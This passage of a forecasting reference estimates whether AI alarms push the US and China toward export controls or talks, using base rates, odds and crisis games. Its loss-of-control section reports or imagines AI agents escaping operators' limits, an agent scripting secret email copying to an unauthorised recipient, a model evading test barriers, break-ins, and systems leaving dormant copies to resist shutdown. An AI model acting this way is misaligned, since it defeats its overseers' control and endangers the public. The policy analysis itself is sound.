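The most direct evidence that alarm led to talks is testimony. In May, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that "shared alarm in Beijing and Washington" over Mythos had prompted the discussions about an emergency channel. Sullivan, who had watched the administration ignore the subject for more than a year, said this had changed "in the past few weeks".

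These witnesses could be wrong about the cause, and they had reasons to favour this one. The officials spoke anonymously, days before a summit at which they hoped to have something to announce, and a response to a common danger sounds better at home than a concession to China. They also knew their own government's reasons much better than Beijing's. Sullivan had left office in January 2025 and had a personal stake in the dialogue, which he had helped to start. Still, the officials' admission of alarm is somewhat more believable because it did not suit their administration's usual talk of winning.

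The obvious alternative explanation is the diplomatic calendar, since every step the two countries took on the talks ladder, except the Geneva session, came at or just before a meeting of their presidents.

| Leaders' meeting | Major AI alarm in the six months before? | Result for AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | None | Agreement to hold talks, which took place in Geneva |
| Lima, November 2024 | None | Human control of nuclear decisions (rung 4) |
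| Busan, October 2025 | None (R1 was nine months old) | No step |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mythos | Agreement in principle to talk |
| Washington, September 2026 | Mythos and Hugging Face | First dialogue (rung 2) and a promised channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Hugging Face | Unwritten understanding on military AI (rung 1) |

Trump said after the Busan meeting in October 2025 that he would visit China the following April and that Xi would come to the United States later, so both summits were planned before Mythos became public. Leaders need results to announce at summits, and an AI dialogue is easy to arrange, particularly when officials can hold it alongside the tariff negotiations. Bessent covered both trade and AI in his November speech, praising the new trade and investment councils and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods before he turned to AI, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*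 (2026), a Phoenix Television report.

The first two rows are the strongest evidence against the idea that alarms drive talks. Biden and Xi opened talks and reached their nuclear understanding without anything like Mythos, and the 2024 text is still the highest rung in the record. The worry about AI in 2023 doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it built up slowly, as ChatGPT became a household name and hundreds of scientists signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Much of that worry had also faded by the meeting in Lima.

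But when Trump and Xi met in Busan, also with trade on the agenda, they did nothing about AI. When they met again seven months later, trade was still on the agenda and AI had become a topic, so a summit was not enough on its own. The main thing that had changed on AI in between was Mythos. However, relations had also become calmer since the truce, and leaders who no longer had to stop a trade war had more time for other subjects. Two meetings are not enough to separate these explanations.

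The six meetings suggest that a joint step on AI requires both a summit and a White House that wants to take that step. Biden's White House wanted talks without being prompted by an alarm, but Trump's was indifferent to them from his inauguration until Mythos. Mythos therefore probably changed the American attitude, while the timing of the two governments' response depended on the calendar and the trade talks provided a venue. Without Mythos, the dialogue might still have begun in 2026, but it would have had to overcome that indifference.

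The case that the Hugging Face attack encouraged talks is much weaker. The September talks came out of the May summit, which took place two months before the attack, so the attack can't have caused them. Nor can it have produced the idea of an incident channel, because the White House wanted one in May and Biden and Xi had discussed one in 2023. The attack might have made the channel seem more urgent, or helped the talks survive the accusations of 8 September. Nobody has published evidence for either effect, and either would be hard to detect.

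Beijing's motives are less clear. Chow reports that high-level concern about AI grew in both countries after Mythos. But the Chinese government had called for AI cooperation in Busan before Mythos appeared, and it had wanted relief from chip controls even longer. A state that has just learned how far it trails its rival has a motive for talks even if it isn't worried about runaway AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing has won concessions in other negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker side.

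Americans can want talks for competitive reasons as well. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control attaché in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue was how the United States would get "visibility into where China is going". If talks are partly a way to study the rival, a government can enter them without intending to hold back. This would explain why Bessent saw no conflict between the Shenzhen understanding and the chip rule three days earlier, and why he praised the understanding and then warned about Chinese models in cyberattacks.

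Most of the racing steps do no better on the same test. The June limits on Anthropic's models were plainly a response to Mythos, and the H20 licences were probably in part a response to DeepSeek. The September accusations continued a complaint from April about Chinese copying, so they can't have started with Hugging Face. Hindustan Times explains the November chip rule without mentioning an AI accident. It points to the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and to spying allegations around Nvidia, both of which gave more influence to those in Washington who wanted tougher measures against China.

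Forecasters who turn this record into base rates can easily count the same success twice. The September dialogue began within 180 days of both Mythos and the July attack on Hugging Face, but the evidence supports crediting it only to Mythos, and only in part. If the incident channel starts working before mid-January 2027, when the 180 days after the Hugging Face attack end, it will look like a result of that attack, even though officials were already discussing the channel in May.

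## Turning the judgements into a probability

A forecaster who has judged an event's message, its attribution and the readiness of governments still has to put a number on what comes next. The procedure below has five steps:

1. Estimate the chance that the event registers with the governments at all.
2. Choose a base rate.
3. Adjust it for the three features.
4. Do this separately for racing and for talks.
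5. Score both forecasts after the deadline.

The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are guesses. Writing them down is useful mainly because other people can see which guess determines the answer and try a different one.

### Will the event register?

AI might become dangerous so gradually that no single event alarms anyone. People who worry about this often compare the public to a frog that fails to notice slowly warming water, and cite experiments by the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and his colleagues. *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, by Liu, Snell and colleagues, describes the first experiment, in which 799 people in the United States each saw a chart about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw whether the local lake had frozen each year. The trend was equally strong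 in both charts, but those who saw the lake chart rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. The data changed at a steady rate, but 73 per cent of people shown a lake chart thought they saw a sudden break, compared with 56 per cent for the temperature chart. Those who thought they saw a break also rated the impact higher. A statistical model built to detect sudden changes made the same mistake, because a small drift in temperature could be ordinary variation between years, whereas a lake either freezes or doesn't. When the charts used records from five real lakes, the gap in ratings was about the same as in the first experiment.

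For AI, this suggests that an event registers more easily if it changes the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Has an AI system ever cut off a city's electricity?" A model's score on a hacking test, by contrast, is one more point on a rising curve.

The experiments do not show how people get used to a growing danger, although advocates sometimes cite them for that. Participants viewed eighty years of data in about two minutes, and Liu and colleagues leave habituation to future research. The participants were also members of the public answering questions about the climate, whereas this forecast depends on how ministers respond to a rival. The finding about charts has passed peer review, and the final version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. But nobody can convert one point on a ten-point scale into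 the chance that a government will react.

The forecaster therefore has to estimate that chance, and one possible test is whether a head of government or a minister publicly cites the event as a reason to act within 30 days. This has to happen in only one capital for racing, but in both for talks. The forecaster might give a first blackout caused by AI a 95 per cent chance of passing this test, and the fifth theft of data by AI agents in a year perhaps 20 per cent. These figures, like all the chosen numbers below, are illustrative.

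### A base rate from seven cases

Seven alarms often come up in discussions of what an AI disaster might lead to. The table shows whether governments adopted a new binding international agreement within three years of each.

| Alarm | Start of the clock | Binding result | Time taken | Within three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | None | – | No |
| Ozone hole | May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | Yes |
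| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Yes |
| SARS | March 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 2005 | 2 years 2 months | Only if a revision counts |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | None | – | No |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | None | – | No |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | Pandemic treaty, May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | No |

Two successes in seven is 29 per cent. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (2 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 33 per cent. The rule keeps a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible or certain because it happened in none or all of a few cases. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, led the World Health Organization's members to revise their regulations on reporting outbreaks. Those regulations are legally binding, so one could fairly count SARS as a third success, which would raise the rate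 to 43 per cent, or 44 per cent with Laplace's rule.

These counts hold if an agreement is dated from when governments adopt its text. If it is dated from when the text takes effect, only Chernobyl still qualifies, because the Montreal Protocol did not enter into force until January 1989. The rate then falls to 14 per cent, or 22 with Laplace's rule. A very generous count by adoption date could include COVID-19, since governments made a small procedural amendment to the health regulations in May 2022. That would make four successes, or 57 per cent. So the seven histories can support anything from 14 to 57 per cent, depending on what the forecaster means by an agreement.

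Even with the definition settled, seven cases are very few. Someone who starts with no idea of the true rate and then sees two successes in seven cases should be 90 per cent confident only that the rate lies between 11 and 60 per cent.

The choice of cases also misleads. People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because treaties followed, and they tend to forget alarms that changed nothing. Adding two less famous alarms, the WannaCry attack and the Huawei phone of 2023, lowers Laplace's figure from 33 to 27 per cent. Only the phone, of these nine cases, was mainly news of a rival's gain in power, so a base rate from accidents and epidemics is very weak evidence of how Washington would respond to another DeepSeek.

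The seven cases were also judged by a different test from the one for AI talks, which requires a new limit on building or using AI within 180 days. The Chernobyl conventions came quickly enough but didn't restrict anyone's reactors, and the Montreal Protocol imposed restrictions but took more than two years. None of the seven passes the stricter test, so Laplace's rule gives 11 per cent. That is the lowest the rule can give for seven cases, however hard the task, so it may well be too high.

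For racing, it is better to count how often the United States has acted in ordinary times. It introduced a new control on chip exports to China in four of the seven half-years from July 2022 to the end of 2025, which is 57 per cent, or 56 per cent with Laplace's rule. This rate is shaky too, because most of those controls date from Biden's presidency and Trump's administration spent much of 2025 loosening its own controls.

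### Adjusting with odds

Odds make it easy to adjust a base rate. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The adjustment is then

> new odds = old odds × message ratio × attribution ratio × readiness ratio

Each ratio compares how often a feature appears before talks with how often it appears when no talks follow. If a forecaster thinks that a feature is twice as common before talks, the ratio is 2, which doubles odds of 0.33 to 0.67. Dividing the new odds by one plus the odds (0.67 / 1.67) gives a probability of 40 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

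Ideally, the ratios would come from history, but the seven cases are too few. For example, both alarms that led to new agreements involved harm that crossed borders. So did four of the other five if we count Fukushima, which is debatable because its fallout reached other countries only in small amounts. The ratio is 1.25 with Fukushima counted, and leaving out that one accident raises it by a third, to 1.67.

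When judging the ratios, a forecaster can mistakenly count the same fact twice or forget what the base rate already includes. For example, proof that a blackout was an accident settles the attribution and also makes the event look more like a shared danger, so raising both ratios would count that proof twice. Choosing the second ratio as if the first were already known avoids this. The base rate matters because most of the seven alarms in the table were shared dangers with a known cause. If the forecast starts from those cases, a new event of that kind should get ratios close to 1.

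The forecast for racing needs its own base rate and its own ratios, because the same feature can make both racing and talks more likely. To combine the two forecasts, the forecaster can estimate how likely talks are with and without a racing step. Suppose racing has a 60 per cent chance, and talks have a 30 per cent chance with racing and 50 per cent without it. The chance of both racing and talks is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 per cent, and the chance of talks without racing is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, so the overall chance of talks is 38 per cent. If the separate forecast for talks was 55 per cent, the forecaster would need to revise at least one of these numbers.

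### Back-casting Claude Mythos Preview

A back-cast applies the method to a past event using only what people knew at the time. Suppose a forecaster in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, wants to estimate the chance that named American and Chinese officials will hold a scheduled meeting on AI within 180 days.

The forecaster knows that Trump is due to visit Beijing soon, that the trade truce is holding, and that his administration has shown no interest in AI talks. The best evidence is what officials will tell the Los Angeles Times in May about shared alarm and plans for an emergency channel, but the forecaster doesn't know that yet and has to leave it out.

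For the base rate, the two governments held one official session on AI, in Geneva, in the six half-years from 2023 to 2025. Laplace's rule gives 25 per cent. The other inputs are illustrative:

- The chance that Mythos registers in both capitals is 80 per cent.
- The message ratio is 1.5. Mythos showed a danger to everyone's computers, but also an American lead that could make Washington complacent.
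- The attribution ratio is 1. Everyone knew who had built Mythos and nobody had used it in an attack, so there was no accusation to obstruct talks.
- The readiness ratio is 2, almost entirely because of the planned summit.

If Mythos registers, the odds of talks are 0.33 × 1.5 × 1 × 2, or about 1, which is a 50 per cent chance. If it doesn't, the summit still happens, so the odds are 0.33 × 2, which is a 40 per cent chance. With an 80 per cent chance that Mythos registers, the overall chance of talks is 48 per cent.

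The last two figures should be kept separate. The chance of talks is 48 per cent given Mythos and would have been 40 per cent without it, so Mythos adds only 8 points. Someone deciding whether to book a negotiating team for the autumn needs the 48 per cent figure, while the 8-point difference is the one to use when asking whether alarms bring governments to the table.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others where they were.

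| Input | Middle value | Range tried | Chance of talks | Change made by Mythos, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the middle | – | – | 48% | +8 |
| Base rate | 25% | 10% to 40% | 24% to 65% | +5 to +8 |
| Readiness ratio | 2 | 1 to 4 | 32% to 65% | +7 to +8 |
| Message ratio | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3 | 35% to 61% | −5 to +21 |
| Attribution ratio | 1 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 44% to 52% | +4 to +12 |
| Chance of registering | 80% | 50% to 100% | 45% to 50% | +5 to +10 |

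The base rate and readiness matter most for the chance of talks, but they hardly affect how much Mythos changes that chance. The message matters most there, and Mythos could even have made talks less likely if officials had mainly seen it as proof of American strength. This ranking depends on the forecaster's ranges. After a mysterious blackout, for example, the forecaster would be as unsure about attribution as about the message, so the two would matter equally.

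A pair of questions on the forecasting website Metaculus shows how easy it is to confuse the two quantities. Eleven forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and 5 per cent if it did neither. A ban would also have been a sign that relations were already bad, so the gap doesn't mean the forecasters thought a ban would itself cut the chance of a treaty by four-fifths. Since the condition came true, the site scored the 1 per cent forecast and annulled the other, so nobody can check the difference between them. Nobody can check the 8 points in the Mythos example either, because we can't observe a 2026 without Mythos.

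For racing, the forecaster in April 2026 might start from the 56 per cent base rate for a new American export control, which is odds of 1.25. Mythos was an American model, so it gave Washington no new reason to fear that China was ahead, and the message ratio is 1. Attribution also gets 1. The coming summit made officials reluctant to offend Beijing, so readiness gets 0.5. The odds fall to 0.63 and the forecast to 38 per cent. (Leaving out the chance that the event doesn't register makes no difference here, since only the summit moves the number.)

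### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far forecasts were from what happened:

> B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these values.) Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecast of 90 per cent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while 60 per cent scores 0.36.

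Both events in the back-cast happened. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a June report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the two presidents agreed in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The talks question resolved "yes" because of the September session in New York, and the racing question resolved "yes" because of the June limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

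| Question | Adjusted forecast | Score | Base rate alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official AI meeting | 48% | 0.27 | 25% | 0.56 |
| New export control | 38% | 0.38 | 56% | 0.20 |
| Average | – | 0.32 | – | 0.38 |

The adjustments improved the forecast for talks and worsened the one for racing. On average, the adjusted forecasts did slightly better than the base rates, but answering 50 per cent to both questions would have done better still. Two questions are also far too few to judge a method by, and the person choosing ratios for a back-cast already knows the outcome. A fair test would need dozens of forecasts written down in advance. Since alarming events are rare, most of those forecasts would have to be about smaller things, such as whether a scheduled meeting takes place or a draft rule is published by a certain date.

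The wording of a question can affect a forecast's score as much as the forecaster's judgement does. If the racing question had asked only about chips, the answer would have been "no", because the next new chip rule came in November, and the same 38 per cent would have scored 0.15. An arbitrary deadline can also decide the result. A forecast that talks would take place within 180 days of the summit at which Biden and Xi agreed to hold them would have been wrong by one day, because the Geneva session of May 2024 took place 181 days after the summit.

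### What crisis games can add

Simulated events are a tempting source of extra data because real ones are so few. RAND runs the best-known AI crisis games, called "Day After". Its analysts used the method to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the AI games. Each took two hours and needed no preparation. At least ten players played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. An expert briefed them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discussed options that their imaginary staff had drawn up. In the second turn, set a week later, they received new facts and had to advise the president again. Notetakers recorded which questions the discussion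 depended on and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

These games produce lists of things to prepare, and Rich Girven of RAND writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". He counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of a single scenario about an AI-made virus, with 119 participants.

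Running the games more times wouldn't make them a sample of how governments behave. In the four that Smith and colleagues describe, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former officials. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the games can't show whether China would accept an offer or believe a warning. The players didn't have to face voters or pay for their decisions, and a two-hour game leaves little time for lobbying. The designers also decided which options the imaginary staff would present. If eight groups out of ten choose talks, that is evidence about those ten groups, and a forecaster shouldn't treat it as an 80 per cent probability that governments would choose talks.

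The choice of players can determine an exercise's result. In a scenario about a Chinese crash programme, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), also in the *Infinite Potential* series, found that players who worried most about falling behind China favoured racing, while those who worried most about safety were more open to an understanding with Beijing. This helps a forecaster decide which beliefs to look for in real officials, but it doesn't show how many officials hold them.

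Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States developed from 2018, has a Chinese team. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) explains the rules. Usually 8 to 12 people form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, secretly or openly, and decides how to divide its research effort across a fixed tree of possible AI advances. The facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' choices together, using scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength and sometimes a roll of the dice.

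The paper draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours in total. States and companies usually found cooperation hard, governments reacted slowly, and good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate. These patterns are weaker evidence for low odds of talks than they seem, because they come from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also judge the outcome of each action during play, so their own views of world politics affect how a game unfolds as well as how they later describe it.

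Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this, and also that their players were mostly young, well educated, and from Europe or North America. Many already worked on AI or were training to. The players found it easier to play Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. To challenge the players' assumptions, the designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, but real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to their expectations.

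So a game should seldom change a ratio by much. It is more useful earlier, when the forecaster is deciding which outcomes to ask about, because players think of moves that a person working alone would miss. A game can also show which fact makes players change their minds. If groups with very different members all reverse their decisions after learning the same fact, the forecaster should find out when real officials would learn it.

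### What forecasting platforms say

The most relevant forecasting-website question about US–China agreements on AI is Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers treaties that control or monitor AI development and stays open until 2040. In July 2025 the forecasters gave a 19 per cent chance of such a treaty by 2030, 30 per cent by 2035 and 40 per cent by 2040. A month later, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16 per cent by 2030 from 22 forecasters.

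These figures are useful for the Mythos back-cast because they predate Mythos. August 2025 to the start of 2030 is about nine half-years, so a 16 per cent chance spread evenly over that period is about 2 per cent per half-year. That is far below the 11 per cent that Laplace's rule gives for a new limit within 180 days of an alarm. Some of the gap is reasonable, since a treaty is harder to get than a published promise and the 2 per cent covers ordinary months as well as alarming ones. But the gap also supports the suspicion that 11 per cent is too high.

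A small change of wording seems to change the forecast a lot. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about whether both countries will have signed such a treaty, not whether they will be party to it. In January 2025 its 19 forecasters gave this a 35 per cent chance by 2030. Signing is easier, because a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. But different people answered the two questions, six months apart, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

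Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market relevant to racing called *AI Warning Signs*. In September 2025 it gave a 59 per cent chance that before 2030 some state would attack another, or threaten to, explicitly because of the other's progress in AI. Few people had bet on it, and threatening is much easier than attacking, so the figure is weak evidence about sabotage. Markets with few traders can also mislead. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* stood at 25 per cent in April 2026, apparently without a single trader, while the machine-written analysis underneath gave a 7 per cent chance.

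None of these questions is about what the two governments would do in the months after a particular alarm. The closest, also from the *Forecasting AI Futures* collection, is whether the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. Its 34 forecasters put the probability at 78 per cent, but "insufficient" could describe a crash programme, a weak treaty or no response at all.

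Forecasting sites could ask better questions. Good Judgment Open (2025), another forecasting site, asked about a US–China trade agreement and counted either a signed text or a joint statement, provided that both governments publicly acknowledged it. The same rule would work for AI. Panels could help estimate the ratios, which crowds rarely do. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, have held a workshop where subject experts and professional forecasters worked from four possible states of the world in 2030. A similar panel could consider one imagined blackout, change only who built the agents, and record how much each member's forecast for talks changes.

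## Forecasting the response to a loss-of-control incident

A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by its operators and they cannot promptly stop it. The imagined blackout qualifies because the engineers needed six days to stop the system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term only for worse cases, in which nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Two governments could therefore read the same logs and disagree about whether there is an emergency.

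The forecast depends heavily on where the harm falls and whether the responsible state admits to it. Four versions of the blackout show this:

- **Contained:** an American company's agents get loose on its own network, and engineers stop them before they reach anyone else.
- **Harm at home:** the agents black out American cities but nothing abroad.
- **Harm abroad:** the American agents black out Chinese cities.
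- **Concealed:** a Chinese company's agents black out American cities, and Beijing knows but denies it.

A forecaster could also consider the same incident with the nationalities swapped. Most of the known incidents involved American systems, but Chinese systems can get past their limits too. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the barriers of a British government test, according to Reuters reporting in Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

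Governments may hear of a contained incident late or not at all. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*.

When the harm is at home, officials first have to notice that AI caused it. A failure of air traffic communications on 13 November, which stopped flights across the United States for several hours, suggests how that might go. That evening, the transportation secretary blamed old switches and copper lines, the homeland security secretary said there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack, and the maker of a new AI tool for air traffic control denied that its product was involved (Rose, Kim and Chappell, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos*, 2026). Sources blamed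 a network update (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). A week later, the White House blamed separate patching and upgrade failures for this and other disruptions (EconoTimes, *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack*, 2026).

Nothing suggests that AI caused the flight stoppage. If it had, investigators would have had to overturn an explanation a cabinet member had already given from the White House. The transportation secretary also asked Congress for money to replace the equipment, which is neither racing nor talks.

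### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Smith and colleagues describe four RAND games that simulated something close to the blackout. The 50 players acted as a National Security Council and all faced the same scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND first ran in spring 2025.

In the first turn, a cyberattack struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world but couldn't tell who was behind them. The players had to decide, without knowing the culprit, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options included military action to deter or defeat a suspected state, and shutting down digital systems.

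A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, that nobody controls them, and that they are spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. The agents have no known motive and don't communicate. The players must then decide what else to do.

Smith and colleagues record which options players favoured, but not votes or a single recommendation from each group. In every run, players tried to work out who was responsible for the attack, because their preferred response depended on it. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war that called for a forceful move to stop Beijing from acting elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China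 to lock down networks.

These responses conflict. To deter a move against Taiwan, the United States would have to mobilise forces near China and conceal which of its own networks had failed. To contain the agents, it would have to tell Chinese engineers which networks had failed and ask them to disconnect some of their own systems, which Beijing would be unlikely to allow while American ships were on their way. Acting on an early guess about what had happened could therefore rule out the right response before anyone had identified it.

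The players found steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps give decision-makers time to attribute the incident before they commit to treating China as an enemy or a partner.

All four groups said in the second turn that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that officials had set up and used beforehand. This result is more reliable than one might expect from a handful of games because the groups were so different. One had a single current or former official among its 12 players, while another was made up entirely of officials, 11 in all.

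But the briefing stated as fact that the agents were acting on their own. A real government would probably not be so sure after a week, and nobody played China. The exercises therefore support the narrow claim that American officials who are convinced that nobody is directing the agents will want Beijing's help. They might seek that help and race at the same time. Players also asked for ways to deter China and others from exploiting the crisis, and in every run some argued for AI-enabled cyberdefence and a plan to keep AI research going through the attack.

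### Why the two governments might talk

A system that nobody controls is useless to both governments, and neither may be able to stop it alone. If the agents in the blackout had rented servers in China, American officials could ask Beijing to shut the servers down, or they could break into them without permission. Gruetzemacher argues that containing a system that has spread across borders requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

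How much help a government needs also depends on whether the system resists being stopped. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which a system deliberately undermines human control. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, may be enough to end an accident. A system that resists might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, so a country that reconnected too early could reinfect the others.

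A timely warning can also prevent a mistaken reprisal. In the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* relays the story from CNN, which quoted a source as saying that the error "almost started a war". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious interest in arguing for cooperation. The incident was a chatbot error rather than a loss of control, and the Americans caught it themselves without calling Beijing. Still, it shows how far a military operation can proceed on a false belief about China, and officials would have much less to check in an unexplained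 blackout than in a cargo list.

Beijing also takes the danger more seriously in official documents than its delegation did in Geneva in May 2024. Four months later, a government-backed safety framework included the possibility that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", which Chinese officials could cite if they wanted to treat an AI's escape as a shared danger.

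### Why they might not

The same incident would also demonstrate what AI can do. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to Prothom Alo. If American agents then cut off the power in Chinese cities, he would have proof, even if Washington called it an accident. Danger can even be a reason to speed up. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", according to Reuters quotes in The Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The column, which calls for both countries to slow down, adds that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering".

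The responsible state also has reasons to keep quiet. An admission would reveal to its rival what the system can do and which project built it. It could also lead to new export controls and demands for compensation. And if the state says nothing, its engineers might still end the incident before anyone traces it. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, the consultant who described the channel's likely triggers, said its durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A government will be slow to send a warning if it expects its rival to use it as intelligence.

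A government may be silent about an incident because it doesn't know about it, not because it is hiding it. Lee and Hedlin explain in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. Beijing has much more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and has no central body for AI safety.

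Suppose a forecaster thinks Beijing is as likely to be hiding an AI's escape as to be unaware of it. If a government stays silent for a week 95 per cent of the time when it is hiding an escape and 70 per cent of the time when it is unaware of one, a week of silence raises the chance of concealment only from 50 to 58 per cent. The forecaster should wait for better evidence, such as deleted server records or an order to a company not to speak.

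A state may also stop concealing an incident, as Moscow did after Chernobyl, and its later openness made agreement easier. Without such openness, the dispute could remain unresolved, like the one over the origins of COVID-19.

AI companies will probably blame the incident on one faulty model or one badly set-up test. In a list of the year's incidents, Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* attributes break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models and by a Google Gemini model, at three organisations each, to misconfigured test environments. This explanation may well be accurate, but it implies that a company can prevent the next incident by fixing its test settings.

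*Will there be warning shots?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, predicts that companies will go further and argue that a disaster happened because the AI was too dumb, so they should build smarter AI. The site campaigns for a halt to frontier development, and this prediction is a guess. Its comparison with COVID-19 is harder to dismiss, because even the suspicion of a laboratory leak did not lead governments to agree to ban the riskiest virus research. The "one faulty model" explanation becomes less plausible each time a different company has the same kind of accident, as at least three companies did in 2026.

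The arguments for talks are strongest when agents are still running on both countries' networks, because then each side needs something from the other within days. Once engineers have stopped the agents, the countries have less need to cooperate, but they still know what the incident revealed about the agents' abilities.

### Estimates for the four versions

The probabilities below are this reference's own untested estimates. They cover three outcomes within 180 days. The first two, a new American control on AI exports to China and a written limit on AI that both governments accept, come from the earlier forecast questions about a blackout. The third is a joint step, meaning that both governments confirm a meeting or message intended to contain the system or prevent a repeat.

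The United States introduced a new chip control in five of the last nine half-years, counting 2026, so Laplace's rule gives a base rate of 55 per cent. The starting point for a written limit is 3 per cent, slightly above what Metaculus forecasters implied for a treaty, because a published promise is easier to get than one. The table shows how much each feature multiplies the odds of an export control and of a written limit.

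| Version | Message: control / limit | Attribution: control / limit | Readiness: control / limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Harm at home | 0.8 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.75 |
| Harm abroad | 1 / 4 | 1 / 0.75 | 0.8 / 1.5 |
| Concealed | 2 / 2 | 1.5 / 0.3 | 1 / 1 |

A contained incident probably won't register with either government, so it leaves the base rates alone.

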